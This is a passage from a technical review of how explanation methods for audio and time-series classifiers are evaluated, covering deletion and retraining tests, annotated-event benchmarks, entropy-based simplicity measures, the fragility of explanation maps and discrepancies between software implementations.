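Low frequencies mattered most on the development set, but on the evaluation set the largest loss came from removing 4,800–6,400 Hz. Removing the highest band improved detection on one set and harmed it on the other. Buck and colleagues nevertheless conclude that low frequencies consistently mattered most.

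Retraining measures whether the remaining data contain enough information for the task, not which information the original model used. Suppose a network identifies speakers by the fundamental frequency of their voices. A network retrained without that frequency could get the pitch from the spacing of the harmonics and perform just as well. The test would then suggest that the fundamental was unimportant, although the original network depended on it.

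The same distinction affects the correlations above. The method overview describes retraining the detector for every band, but the formula for the change in the anomaly score describes only masking the band. If the changes came from retrained detectors, the correlations would not measure faithfulness to the original detector.

### Artificial data with known answers

If researchers create the data themselves, they know which features determine the label and can check a map without removing anything. Vielhaben and colleagues did this with a task of detecting four frequencies, where LRP put 94% of its positive relevance on the correct ones. But a network may predict the label correctly without relying on the features that determine it.

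The check can also miss part of the reason for a prediction. In that task, the label for "5 and 16 cycles" also means that 32 and 53 cycles are absent. The network has to respond to their absence to distinguish this label from the one for all four frequencies. Absent frequencies have values near zero, so their attributions are also near zero when the baseline is zero. The localisation score leaves them out too, so a map can get a perfect score without showing that their absence contributed to the prediction.

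With strong noise, the localisation score fell to 0.80. The difference disappeared when the researchers ignored frequencies above 60 cycles, which contained only noise. They concluded that the explanation methods mix a small part of the relevance with noise. But the network itself may have responded slightly to the noise, in which case the maps were right. Knowing the labels is not enough to decide between the two.

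### Annotated events

Real recordings can provide approximate answers if people have marked when each sound occurs. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) used this principle in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, with tasks that include detecting the word "little" in speech, detecting speech, music or dogs in AudioSet clips, and counting kick drums in artificial drum sequences. They masked random stretches of each recording, ran the model on about 3,000 masked versions, and fitted three kinds of surrogate to the outputs. They then measured how well each surrogate's scores separated 100-millisecond segments inside the annotated events from those outside, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

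All the surrogates scored almost 1 for the spoken word. Across the tasks, a random forest, which can represent combinations of segments, did better than linear surrogates. Noise was the better fill for drums, but zeros were better for the AudioSet tasks, so no single fill was best for every task in the benchmark.

A deletion test ranked the methods differently. For drums, SHAP came first in the deletion test but last when judged against the annotations. The deletion test may still be right, because it measures the effect on the model, while the annotations mark where the event is. For example, a model may use background sound to judge how loud a drum is, so deleting that background would change the count even though no drum occurs there.

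Annotations can also include too much. Most of a drum hit's energy comes at the start, but the annotations cover the whole recording. When Bolaños and colleagues kept only the first quarter of a second, the best method's score rose to nearly 1 and the order of the methods stayed the same. Rough annotations may therefore be good enough to rank methods, at least for drums.

The benchmark's main assumption is that the model uses nothing outside the event. To make this more plausible, Bolaños and colleagues tested only correct predictions, and for AudioSet only those with fairly high scores. But a model can reach a correct prediction through a shortcut. In a separate experiment, they added coughs to "happy" speech, and the trained model's score for recognising happiness rose from 0.761 to 0.943 on the same scale. An explanation that correctly highlighted a cough would fail a test based on annotations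 of happy speech.

The benchmark tests explanations only along the time axis. A frequency version would need annotations of the frequencies in each event. General knowledge of a sound is a poor substitute for these annotations. For example, the typical pitch range of female voices does not include the harmonics that Vielhaben and colleagues' waveform network also used.

### Entropy and the number of features

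Simplicity is also hard to compare between spaces, because entropy, the usual measure, depends on the number of features. With $p_i = |\phi_i| / \sum_j |\phi_j|$ as the share of feature $i$,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i.$$

Entropy is 0 if one feature has the whole score and $\ln n$ if all $n$ features score the same. If one feature has 90% of the total and the others share the rest equally, the entropy is 0.78 with 100 features and 1.25 with 10,000, although the main feature has the same share in both.

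The entropy $H$ is easier to interpret as $e^H$, the number of equally scored features that would have the same entropy. The table gives $e^H$ for the average entropies on AudioMNIST, assuming that Vielhaben and colleagues used natural logarithms.

| Method and space | Features | Entropy | Equivalent number | Share of all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, frequency | 4,000 | 6.00 | 403 | 10% |
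| LRP, time | 8,000 | 6.69 | 804 | 10% |
| LRP, both | 40,000 | 7.26 | 1,422 | 4% |
| Integrated gradients, frequency | 4,000 | 6.97 | 1,064 | 27% |
| Integrated gradients, time | 8,000 | 7.14 | 1,261 | 16% |
| Integrated gradients, both | 40,000 | 8.52 | 5,014 | 13% |

Vielhaben and colleagues inferred from the entropies that frequencies were the most informative features for the network. Relative to the size of the space, however, LRP's frequency map is no more concentrated than its time map, and the frequency map from integrated gradients is the least concentrated of the three.

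The equivalent number is more useful for judging how much a reader has to look at, and the share for judging how selective the explanation is. Dividing each feature into ten equal pieces multiplies the equivalent number by ten, although the picture looks the same and the share does not change. Adding thousands of irrelevant features lowers the share without making the important ones any easier to read, and the equivalent number stays the same.

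The sparsity measure of Rezaei and Liu, described earlier, similarly accounts for the size of the space. It rises when a map gains features that score zero. Before the exponent is applied, a map with two equal peaks and zeros elsewhere has a sparsity of 0.889 with 10 features and 0.999 with 1,000. The map's entropy is the same in both cases.

This measure also has a weakness, because it first rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If 1,000 features score 1.00 and one scores 1.01, rescaling turns the map into a single peak with a sparsity of 1, even though the entropy of the original scores is almost at its maximum. The problem doesn't arise in maps with many scores near zero, but a researcher who compares spaces automatically should check for it.

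### Maps that change while the prediction stays the same

A test on one recording is of limited use if an almost identical recording has a different map. Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, studied this with 100 recordings and three networks that detect computer-generated music. They made small changes to the recordings that substantially altered the Grad-CAM and LRP maps but not the predicted labels. Automatic measures of sound quality rated many of the altered recordings as close to the originals, though the study did not include listeners.

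These maps are therefore weak evidence in an audit if someone with an interest in the result can alter the recording. But a changed map may still be correct, since the network may reach the same label in a different way after the change. Deletion tests on the original and altered recordings would help to distinguish an unstable explanation from an unstable model.

Rezaei and Liu instead measured stability under random noise. In each explanation space, they added noise with a standard deviation equal to 1% of the features' standard deviation. For one network trained on the power use of kitchen appliances, noise in the difference space changed the predicted probability about 30 times as much as noise in the time domain. Inverting the difference transform adds up the differences up to each sample, so independent noise of size $\sigma$ in each difference grows to about $\sigma \sqrt n$ at sample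 $n$. The same percentage of noise can therefore disturb the input much more in one space than in another.

In the same experiments, maps over time and frequency were among the most stable in 20 of 27 cases. The stability formula may favour these maps because it divides the total change in a map by the number of features. If the total is the Euclidean distance, independent changes of similar size in every score give a smaller result when there are more features.

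### What existing software can test

For *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub in December 2025 and found six packages that met their criteria. Of the 52 measures for evaluating explanations in these packages, 44 work with time series, but only two were designed specifically for time series, and none for explanations over frequencies or over time and frequency. Of the 51 explanation methods, only DFT-LRP produces such explanations for models that take time samples. The review does not include the package by Kechris and colleagues, so it understates what is available for producing explanations.

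Peter and colleagues warn against simply applying existing deletion measures to frequencies, because a small change to one frequency can affect the whole signal. Many measures also treat features as independent, although neighbouring samples depend on each other.

A standard method can give different results in different software. Peter and colleagues ran two implementations of integrated gradients on the same ECG network, with the same zero baseline and 50 steps. The rank correlation between their scores averaged −0.14 over 443 recordings, so the two rankings were almost unrelated. Four other methods gave identical results in the packages compared.

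Both programs should approximate the same integral, so at least one probably computed something else or explained a different output. In the example Peter and colleagues show, only one map highlighted the M-shaped pattern that cardiologists expect for that heart condition. This makes the map more plausible but does not prove that the program is correct. A better check, which requires no medical knowledge, is to add up each program's scores and compare the sum with the difference between the network's outputs for the recording and the baseline. A large mismatch would indicate an error, though matching totals would not prove that the individual scores are right.
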